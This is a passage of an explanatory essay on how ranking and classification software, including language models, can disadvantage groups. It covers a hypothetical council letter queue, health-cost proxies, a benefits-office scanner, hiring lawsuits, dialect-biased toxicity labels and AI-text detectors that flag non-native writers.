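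People rightly accept ranking in hospitals, because treating patients strictly in order of arrival would leave someone with a heart attack waiting behind someone with a sprained ankle. But a triage nurse sees every patient, and a patient whose pain gets worse can go back to the desk. Someone who has written to the council can't tell that it has put their letter behind others, and perhaps only software has processed it so far.

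### From a target to a place in line

Ranking software starts with a target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. The files don't show which of last year's letters were urgent, so the designer has to choose something they do contain, such as whether a clerk passed the letter to a manager. The model learns from those examples to score new letters. The software sorts the letters by score, and clerks read from the top until they run out of time.

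A deployer chooses the threshold of an ordinary classifier, but in a queue the number of staff sets the cut-off. If $s_i$ is the score of letter $i$ and clerks can read $C$ letters in a day, then

$$r_i = 1 + (\text{number of letters } j \text{ with } s_j > s_i), \qquad \text{read today if } r_i \le C$$

Suppose clerks can read 30 letters a day, and a model gives a score of 0.62 to a letter from a resident whose boiler has failed. On a quiet day, 24 letters score higher, so hers is 25th and a clerk reads it that day. The day after a storm, 70 letters about flooding score higher, so the same letter with the same score is 71st and has to wait. Hiring another clerk might help her more than improving the model.

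A clerk who reads from the top can put aside a letter that the software ranked too high, but he doesn't see one that it ranked too low.

### Two hundred urgent letters

Suppose a council receives 10,000 letters a month and its clerks can read 600 of them on the day they arrive. Two hundred of the month's letters are urgent, such as those that mention a gas smell or an eviction the next morning. If clerks read in order of arrival, they read about 12 of the urgent letters on the first day. The council then buys a ranker that puts 150 of the urgent letters among the 600 read on the day they arrive.

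| Order | Urgent letters read the same day | Urgent letters that wait | Other letters read the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 12 | 188 | 588 |
| The council's ranker | 150 | 50 | 450 |
| A perfect ranker | 200 | 0 | 400 |

The ranker puts 50 people's urgent letters behind 450 less urgent ones. The clerks had time to read all 200 urgent letters and 400 others, so the ranking caused the delay, not a shortage of clerks.

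Under the old system, on average, only three of the 50 would have been near enough to the front on the day they wrote, and the rest would have waited too. Of the 150 whose letters the ranker found, about 141 would otherwise have waited. A council's decision to give up the ranker to spare those three people would be hard to defend.

This calculation covers only the first day, and the ranker can do worse later. In arrival order, a letter moves forward as clerks clear the ones ahead of it. In a ranked queue, tomorrow's higher-scoring letters go in front. If clerks can answer only 9,500 letters a month, arrival order makes everybody's wait a little longer each month, while the ranked queue leaves roughly 500 letters a month at the bottom that nobody ever reads. The usual remedy is to let priority grow with time:

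$$\text{priority}_i = s_i + a \, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of days the letter has waited and $a$ is the number of points it gains per day. With scores from 0 to 100 and three points a day, a letter that scored 10 and has waited three weeks ranks above a new letter that scored 70. If the 10 was a mistake, the resident still waits too long, but not indefinitely.

The 50 are also unlikely to be a random sample, because software makes more errors with some groups of writers than with others. What the model is trained to predict can also bias the queue. If it learns from letters that clerks passed to a manager, it will probably favour people who were already good at getting attention, for example by quoting case numbers and copying in their councillor.

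### Spending as a stand-in for sickness

A well-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial software to decide which patients with complicated illnesses to offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whom the software scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others with fairly high scores.

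Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure. The software didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent around $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Patients who had gone without treatment therefore cost less and got lower scores.

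The software was flawed because it used cost as a proxy for need. This flaw appeared only when the researchers compared its scores with a measure of health, since a test of how well it predicted costs would have shown no problem.

They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick in both groups. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. When the researchers and the company changed only what the model predicts, to a mix of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%.

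Newspapers identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. In October 2019 New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth to demand evidence that the product did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about care. Patients whom the software ranks too low still have no particular reason to suspect it, because the hospital never offers them the extra nurse and they don't see anything taken away.

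### Letters to a benefits office

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, already runs a system similar to the council's queue. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record from November 2025, describes software that reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day. One tool looks for eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug or alcohol misuse. Staff check its daily list of people who may need urgent help before passing cases on. Another tool sorts the remaining letters by topic, such as a change of address.

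Both tools use BART, a language model from Facebook that is very small by current standards. The version they use estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The software turns each label into a sentence, such as "This letter is about suicide", and the model estimates how likely that sentence is to follow from the letter. If the probability passes a threshold, the letter goes on the list.

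The testing was thin for a system of this scale. The developers used at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details blacked out, and made sure the model got all the test documents right. They also used this material to choose the thresholds, so the perfect result is less impressive. Even if the 15 documents had been realistic and not used to choose the thresholds, getting all 15 right would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18% for that theme.

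Staff then reviewed the software's results every day in a controlled trial and adjusted the thresholds, which DWP says improved precision. That helps the staff who read the list, but raising a threshold usually lowers recall, and the record doesn't include a figure for how many vulnerable people the tool misses.

The record lists "Appeals and review" as "N/A" on the grounds that the output doesn't affect whether anyone gets a benefit or how much, which is fair as far as money is concerned. The department also kept its existing casework, so a claimant whose letter the scanner misses should get the same service as before, as long as managers don't cut that casework because they now trust the list. But a claimant in danger whose letter is missed waits longer for help than if the tool had flagged it, and an appeal about payments would not make up for that delay.

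In January 2025 the Guardian reported that the department had not told claimants that software was reading their letters, and that an internal assessment had concluded they did not need to know. The public record followed ten months later. It lists no sensitive attributes in the data because the software removes personal details first. Even so, the daily list links claimants to themes such as suicide or drug misuse through a reference number that staff can use to find the claimant's file. Most people in crisis would probably accept that for a quick phone call. The Independent reported that the department had shelved at least half a dozen other AI prototypes but kept this one, which suggests that officials found it useful.

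### Debtors worth calling

People want to be near the top of the council's queue or the benefits office's list, but not a debt collector's. On 29 October 2026, after examining a sample of agencies, the Dutch data protection authority warned that debt collectors' growing use of AI could lead to wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment. According to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026), agencies use AI to estimate the chance of collecting a debt and to search registers and the internet for debtors' contact details, bank details and social media activity. Drimble's *Incassobureaus zetten AI in om te bepalen of jij kunt betalen* (2026) reports that where people live, their credit scores and their payment history help determine whom staff approach first.

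An agency would sensibly rank people by expected return, which is the chance of payment times the size of the debt. Suppose a pensioner owes €400 and the model estimates an 80% chance that she will pay, while a builder owes €2,000 with a 10% chance. Their expected returns are €320 and €200, so the agency calls the pensioner first. She may be likely to pay because she has the money, or because bills frighten her into skipping meals to pay them. Her payment history could look much the same in either case. An agency whose target is "debts successfully collected" has no reason to distinguish between these two reasons.

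The same software could also help people who can't pay, because an agency that can identify them may stop sending letters and adding fees. That depends on how the agency treats low scores, and people won't know if they have one.

Katja Mur, a member of the authority's board, said that AI can make mistakes too. The authority wants an accountable member of staff involved in every important decision. It is unclear whether the order of a call list counts as one, and the agency might say that a human makes every call. In 2024, the Dutch government had already agreed that AI at debt collectors could be risky, in reply to members of parliament who asked about Intrum, a large collector, and software that scans possibly sensitive letters.

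### Job applicants

Employers face the same problem as the council, with more money at stake. A popular vacancy can attract far more applications than a recruiter can read, and applicants now use AI to write them. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), from the same Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports strong growth in the use of AI in recruitment by both employers and applicants.

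The leading legal case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley brought in 2023 against Workday, whose software large employers use to handle job applications. According to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026), Mobley alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. He and the other plaintiffs say it discriminates against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at job qualifications. The health software also ignored race, which weakens that defence.

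Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case go ahead. In May 2025 she allowed older applicants to join a collective claim, finding that the software's rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law. She also allowed a claim that the software can use gaps in an applicant's work history as a proxy for illness, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, concluded that a vendor may be directly liable as the employer's agent when its software does part of the hiring.

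On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the broader class action the plaintiffs want. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers choose whether to switch on the ranking features and make every decision themselves, and that for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

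This may well be true, and it would be a good reason to drop somebody from the claim. It also shows how hard a ranking is to contest, because applicants can't see whether the employer had switched the feature on, let alone where they ranked. Experts cited in Claims Journal say there has been little litigation over such tools partly because many applicants don't know when employers use them.

Workday argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison could miss a real difference, because most applicants are rejected or hear nothing from any employer. Suppose employers without the feature interview 5% of older applicants and employers with it interview 3%. Then 95% of older applicants in one group and 97% in the other are rejected or hear nothing, and no individual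 could tell which group they were in. For every 10,000 older applicants, the gap is 200 interviews. Finding it requires interview rates by age, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, another maker of recruiting software, in California. They allege that it gathers information about applicants and scores their chance of success from 0 to 5 without telling them. They argue that the score is a consumer report, like a credit report, which people have a legal right to see and correct, so they don't need to prove bias. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants and employers provide. If the plaintiffs won, applicants could see the score and dispute it, which is much closer to an appeal than anything in the Workday case.

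### Whether a person decides

Workday, DWP and the debt collectors can all point out that a human makes the final decision, and some regulators accept a version of this. The Dutch government told parliament that, on the data protection authority's reading, automated risk selection needs no specific law if any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. That condition works when software selects people for inspection, because an official can look at the file before anything bad happens to the person at the top of the list. In a queue for help, the people at risk are at the bottom, and their wait begins before any human has looked at their case. EU regulators also regard ranking people as more than sorting.

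When software ranks 500 applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the recruiter decides among those 50, but the ranking alone rules out the other 450.

Reviewers also tend to follow the software even when they can see everybody. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 jobs with advice from a simulated AI. For each job they saw five candidates, one clearly unqualified, and picked three. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose White and non-White men at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, so did they, and they followed strongly biased advice up to about 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand reduced the effect by 13%. The participants were not professional recruiters, who may be more sceptical of software but also have less time per application.

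Position affects what people choose even without advice. In an experiment published in 2007, Pan and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Google's search results for some students. The students still mostly clicked near the top, even though the better results were now further down.

People don't always defer. Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial in a Wisconsin county where the court received risk scores for some arrested people and not for others. The scores had little overall effect on bail decisions, though the court saw every defendant either way. Deferring can also be right. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a job test and found that managers who overruled it more often ended up with hires who left sooner. If a ranking is good, a rule that staff should trust their own judgment over it could leave everyone worse off.

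In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could enrol patients whom the software had not selected automatically. They corrected a small part of the bias, far less than having the software predict a better target would have. Those doctors knew their patients, an advantage the council's clerks don't have.

The clerks could check the ranker by reading letters from below the cut-off, but this would be slow. The 9,400 letters there include 50 urgent ones, or about one in 188. To have a 95% chance of finding one, clerks would have to read about 560 letters chosen at random, nearly as many as they can read on the day of arrival in a month. They could spread the work out by setting aside three of the 30 daily places for random letters. After a year they would have read 720 and found about four urgent ones, enough to estimate that the ranker misses between 15 and 130 a month.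 That range is wide, but the council would have no estimate if clerks read only the top of the list.

The council could also tell each resident the date by which a person will read their letter, so that a resident who has heard nothing by then has grounds to complain.

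## Unequal errors across dialects and groups

The council's ranker misses 50 of each month's 200 urgent letters. Suppose 40 of the 200 come from residents who learned English as a second language, and the ranker shows a clerk 20 of those (50%) on the day they arrive, compared with 130 of the other 160 (81%). Second-language writers would then send 20% of the urgent letters but 40% of the ones the ranker misses.

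Both groups still do better with the ranker than they would if clerks read letters in order of arrival. Clerks read 6% of all letters on the first day, so they would reach about two of the 40 and ten of the 160. Going back to that would treat everyone alike, but 18 more second-language writers with an urgent problem would have to wait. This is a good reason to keep a ranker, though not necessarily this one. The table adds two invented alternatives.

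| Order | Second-language writers' urgent letters read the same day (of 40) | Other urgent letters read the same day (of 160) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| The council's ranker | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| The same ranker, with places shifted between the groups | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| A ranker that works equally well on both groups | 32 | 130 | 162 |

Shifting places between groups brings recall to 75% for every group, but it makes ten people wait in place of ten others. With the better ranker, 12 more second-language writers get places, and the only letters that lose theirs are 12 that weren't urgent. So the council should find out why the current ranker does worse on second-language writers' letters before it starts shifting places.

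Second-language writers are also more likely to have an urgent letter ranked so low in the queue that clerks never reach it, which would leave them worse off than before the council bought the software.

### Which errors to compare

Researchers usually compare groups by recall (a gap of 31 percentage points for the council's ranker) and false positive rate. Which gap matters more depends on what the flag does. In a queue for help, the gap in recall matters more, because a false positive only means that a clerk reads a letter early. If the software labels letters "abusive", the gap in false positive rate matters more, because polite residents in some groups are more likely to have the label wrongly added to their file.

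Another reasonable demand is equal precision, meaning that a flag is as likely to be right for one group as for another. Otherwise, clerks will learn to discount flags for the group where they are often wrong. But if the groups have different base rates, a classifier with equal recall and equal false positive rates can't also have equal precision unless it raises no false alarms.

The council's numbers show why. Suppose second-language writers send 1,000 of the 10,000 letters, and 4% of their letters are urgent, compared with 1.8% of everyone else's. A ranker with 75% recall and a 4.6% false positive rate for both groups would fill the 600 places like this:

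| | Second-language writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters caught | 30 of 40 | 120 of 160 |
| Other letters wrongly flagged | 44 of 960 | 406 of 8,840 |
| Precision | 41% | 23% |

The error rates are identical, but false alarms come only from letters that aren't urgent, and the second group has far more of those for each urgent one. In a formula, with base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

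$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

If $r$ and $f$ are the same for both groups but $\pi$ differs, precision must differ too. The council could set precision at 25% for both groups and keep recall at 75%, but it would then wrongly flag 9.4% of second-language writers' ordinary letters and 4.1% of other people's. The extra flags would help second-language writers in this queue. If the label were "abusive", though, the same error rates would put more than twice the share of innocent people from one group under suspicion. A vendor who calls a classifier fair has therefore chosen one meaning of fairness, and the buyer should ask which one.

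### Labels from people who don't know the dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Its speakers can say "I saw his ass yesterday" to mean only that they saw him. Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores how toxic a text is, gave that sentence 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce a study of where such scores come from.

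"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which paid online workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language, and estimated each tweet's dialect with a separate model. In both collections, workers were more likely to give a toxic label to tweets that resembled African American English, and classifiers trained on the labels showed the same bias. One classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The other wrongly marked 26.0% of non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% in white-aligned English. It also classified as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labelled as hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in African American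 English.

Overall accuracy would have hidden this problem. The first classifier was more accurate on the dialect (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Those figures are compatible only if workers had labelled at least 87% of the dialect tweets in the test as offensive, so a classifier that called nearly everything offensive usually matched their labels. Part of the skew probably arose because the collectors had started their search for tweets with a list of terms from a hate speech database.

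Sap and colleagues had new workers label 1,351 tweets to check whether the workers' unfamiliarity with the dialect mattered. Workers who saw only the text judged that a dialect tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among workers told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to think about the author's likely race. Some of these workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of all the workers were White. Either way, the instructions changed how workers labeled the same tweets.

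Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same problem in five datasets. Classifiers trained on each one called African American English abusive at substantially higher rates. Hiring a more diverse group of labellers may not be enough to fix this. According to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), labellers' race made no difference to how they rated posts in the dialect, but those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate such posts as toxic.

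### Thin data and accidental clues

A classifier can also do badly on a group because it was trained on little of the group's writing. This probably explains some of the difference between Indian and Australian English in the sentiment tests described earlier. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. One reason is that the filters developers use to remove toxic text before training disproportionately remove the dialect. A biased classifier can therefore reduce how much of the dialect later language models are trained on.

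Classifiers may also rely on features associated with a group. If most training texts that contain the word "gay" are insults, a classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse and flags a man who says he is gay. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces this finding to 2018 research that proposed testing for the problem with artificial sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

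A classifier can rely on clues that no human reader would see. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a classifier to distinguish human-written from AI-written Czech. At first it recognised 71.6% of native schoolchildren's essays as human, but only 52.4% of essays by foreigners learning Czech. The children's files, however, contained non-breaking spaces, invisible characters that keep two words on the same line. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, accuracy on the children's essays fell to 42.4%, which showed that the apparent bias against foreigners came from a formatting quirk.

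### Software that looks for AI writing

Teachers, publishers and employers now use classifiers to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A false positive here is an accusation of cheating. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$ after reading everything before it, then for a text of $N$ tokens

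$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

If a model gives every token in a text a one-in-twenty chance, the text's perplexity is 20. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because models pick likely words. Text by someone with a vocabulary of 3,000 English words also tends to have low perplexity.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89.

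The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and the false positive rate fell to 12%. When they simplified the American essays, the rate for those essays rose to 57%. Detectors caught up to 100% of a set of essays that ChatGPT wrote from scratch, but only 13% after a single instruction to use more literary language. Both honest and dishonest students could therefore use AI to avoid an accusation.

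This is a small sample, and the essays differ in more than the writer's first language. The TOEFL is a timed exam that rewards a standard structure, whereas an eighth-grader's essay can be more loosely organized. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, argues that such gaps may come partly from the conditions under which a group usually writes. The cause makes no difference to a student facing a disciplinary hearing, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the detector.

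Later results are much more varied. The table gives the share of human-written texts that detectors wrongly flagged.

| Study | Detector | Texts by second-language writers | Comparison texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Average of seven, 2023 | 61% (TOEFL) | 5% (American eighth-graders) |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme, a commercial product | 23% (the same TOEFL essays) | 0% (the same American essays) |
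| Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme | 2% (learners of Czech) | 1% (Czech schoolchildren) |
| Park and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT | 25% (academic manuscripts) | 32% (the same manuscripts after editing) |
| Park and colleagues | MAGE | 17% (academic manuscripts) | 8% (the same manuscripts after editing) |

In Czech, learners' essays were less predictable than native children's, the opposite of the English pattern. Learners everywhere use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their writing more predictable, and make grammar mistakes, which make it less predictable. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that the mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because its word endings are complicated. Plagramme flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays, but its scores had almost no relationship with predictability, so something else must explain those flags.

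*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids comparing different people by pairing each of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, an editing company. On texts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Several of the detectors with the highest rates are old and flag almost everything, so the 100% is a poor guide to the detectors a university would buy. Editing made some detectors more likely to flag a text and others less likely, as the table shows for Fast-DetectGPT and MAGE, so a writer can't protect herself by polishing her English if she doesn't know which detector her university uses.

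*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva et al., 2025) is the largest test of group differences and reports the least alarming results. It tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, looking for bias by gender, race, economic disadvantage and English-learner status. Only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and attribute showed an effect that was both statistically significant and sizeable, and these effects didn't consistently favour either side. The main exception was that most detectors flagged English learners' essays more often. Essays by poorer students were, if anything, less likely to be flagged. Desklib, the best detector by a wide margin, had a difference of only about a tenth of a percentage point between English learners and others, so some of the gap seems to result from using bad detectors.

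#### Whether better engineering can close the gap

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that no detector can avoid the problem if it sees only one text and doesn't know how the student normally writes. The argument rests on a standard result in statistics. Let $d_g$ measure how different group $g$'s writing is from AI output, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (no overlap). A detector that catches a share $r$ of AI texts must then have a false positive rate for that group of at least

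$$f_g \ge r - d_g$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts. If $d_g$ is 0.98 for native speakers, the formula allows a false positive rate of zero. If $d_g$ is 0.80 for learners, any such detector must falsely flag at least 10% of their texts.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't determine how large the overlap is in practice. Longer texts give a detector more evidence, so the overlap should shrink. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under its 300-word minimum. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, had low false positive rates on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers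 relaxed the confidence threshold and also counted essays marked as "mixed".

A low average error rate can still hide a higher rate for one group. If a detector flags 1% of all honest essays and learners write a tenth of those essays, it could be flagging up to 10% of the learners' honest essays.

### Favourable words and unfavourable decisions

The detectors and abuse filters above only classify text. A general language model can both write about a group and classify its members, so researchers can compare the two tasks in the same model.

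Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, borrowed a technique from research on accents, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English, put each version into a sentence such as 'A person who says "..." tends to be', and recorded the probability that the model gave to various next words. They never mentioned race. A log ratio of the probabilities measures how strongly a model links a word $x$ to the dialect:

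$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid \text{dialect version of tweet } i)}{P(x \mid \text{standard version of tweet } i)}$$

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after each dialect tweet and 0.2% after each translation, $q$ would be log 2, or about 0.69. A $q$ of zero would mean the dialect made no difference.

They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models' hidden associations were on the whole more negative than any that researchers had recorded among Americans since the 1930s.

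The models' decisions followed the hidden associations. When matching people to jobs, they linked the dialect most strongly to work such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English to professor, psychologist and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. These results show that dialect alone can shift a model's choice, but they don't predict real sentences, because no court decides cases from a tweet.

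Training models on human feedback, which developers use to make them polite and helpful, mainly reduced open prejudice. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of adjectives about African Americans rose from −0.2 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to +1.0 in GPT-3.5, which did. For adjectives about dialect speakers, it rose only from −1.1 to −1.0. Larger models also understood the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers removed open racism because they knew to look for it, but had no measures against the hidden kind.

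#### Newer models and other dialects

The models in that study are now outdated, but the finding has held for at least one newer generation. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from around 2024 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the dialect versions worse on nearly every trait, though most differences were small to moderate when the model saw one tweet at a time. Contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found, telling the models which dialect a tweet was in often made the bias larger, so even open bias may be less solved than it looked.

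They also tried to remove the bias by training one model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the difference on about half the traits and increased it on others, including intelligence.

Other dialects have had less attention. Kondapally and colleagues cite research in which models attributed more negative traits to speakers of certain German dialects than to speakers of standard German. The test is difficult to extend to other dialects because it needs pairs of texts that mean the same thing. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a study of housing decisions, used a language model to write 260 sentences in two Nigerian varieties of English and had two native speakers check them. Such a test measures the reaction to model-written Nigerian English, which may differ from what Nigerians write.

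### Names on a résumé

Results are very different in tests that signal race or gender through names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models approved men and women in matched pairs of résumés. The oldest, GPT-3.5, favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini) showed no clear gap. Models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more.

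*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found no consistent direction of bias. It compared résumés with names that suggest a gender or race with the same résumés without names. One Claude model rated well-qualified résumés with names from all three racial groups above the nameless versions, while a Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower with names from any of the three groups than without a name. A recruiter who switched models could unknowingly change which candidates benefit.

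These results are compatible with the dialect experiments. Developers have trained models to handle open signals of group membership, such as names, carefully, perhaps too carefully in some cases, but grammar is a hidden signal. The same model might slightly favour a job applicant with a Black-sounding name and a cover letter in standard English, yet mark down a second applicant for the dialect she writes in. A gap of 5.8 percentage points in favour of women is also harmful, because 1,000 men would get 58 fewer approvals than 1,000 women with matching résumés.

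### One at a time or side by side

How a system asks for a judgment also changes the bias. In the study by Kondapally and colleagues, showing the dialect tweet next to its translation increased the average size of the difference by 52% for DeepSeek-V3, the model with the largest change. Some models from Meta's Llama family didn't show a consistent increase.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found a similar effect for gender, race and religion. They rewrote existing bias tests in two forms, one that asks about a single person, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and one that makes the model choose between Mary and James. In favourable scenarios like this, Llama 3.1 70B treated men and women alike when asked about one at a time, but picked the woman about 88% of the time when it had to choose. When asked whether a man or a woman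 was more likely to have made a toxic remark, it picked the man about 98% of the time. Qwen3.6, a newer model, split the favourable choices almost evenly but also blamed men for most of the toxic remarks.

Asking the models to reason step by step made the bias stronger when they had to choose, and telling them to choose at random didn't produce even choices. The difference between the two forms disappeared when the prompt had enough information to settle the answer. For the council, this suggests that comparing a gas leak with a pothole is fairly safe, but comparing two vague letters about damp is riskier because the software may choose based on what it associates with the writers. The council's ranker avoids some of this risk by scoring each letter separately.

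### Testing the sorting as well as the writing

The council could easily miss all of this if it tested its model only by reading the text the model generates. An official who asked GPT-4 to describe Black Americans would have read a list of compliments and approved the model. Rules that reserve their strictest checks for generated text encourage this kind of test and exempt the ranker from those checks, even though the ranker is where the prejudice can affect someone.

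Other comparisons within one model also found more bias in indirect tests than in direct ones. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-4o showed significant bias in one of 12 scenarios when researchers asked it directly. When it decided what simulated people would do, their behaviour differed by group in 11 of the 12, and the average gap between groups rose from 0.08 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 means no difference. This is weaker evidence about sorting than Hofmann's, because a model playing a character may reproduce a stereotype that it wouldn't apply to a real applicant. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a study in which models that passed direct tests still paired men's and women's names with stereotyped words.

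Generated text can also contain hidden bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model writing that a woman "daydreams about being a doctor" while a man "pursues his dream" of it. A filter for offensive language would pass both sentences. An attentive reader could notice the difference, but a clerk who sees a letter ranked 71st has nothing to compare it with.

Reading random letters from the bottom of the queue would turn up only about four urgent ones a year, too few to show the council how its ranker's errors differ between groups. A version of Hofmann's test would work better. The council could collect 100 urgent letters from second-language writers, have someone rewrite each in fluent English with the same facts, and run both versions through the ranker. If 50 of the originals and 80 of the rewrites make the cut, people are losing their place because of how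 they write. The council wouldn't need a record of any other resident's first language. The test would miss cases where a person leaves out the most important fact because they don't know a word like "eviction", since a faithful rewrite would leave it out too.

The same experiment suggests that generation could make classification fairer if a language model rewrote every letter in plain standard English before the ranker scored it. This resembles what ChatGPT did for the TOEFL essays, though nobody in these studies tried it on a queue. Clerks should still read the original, since a rewrite that turns "I smell gas" into "there is an unpleasant odour" could send the letter to the bottom of the queue.

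## Consent and the law on classifying people

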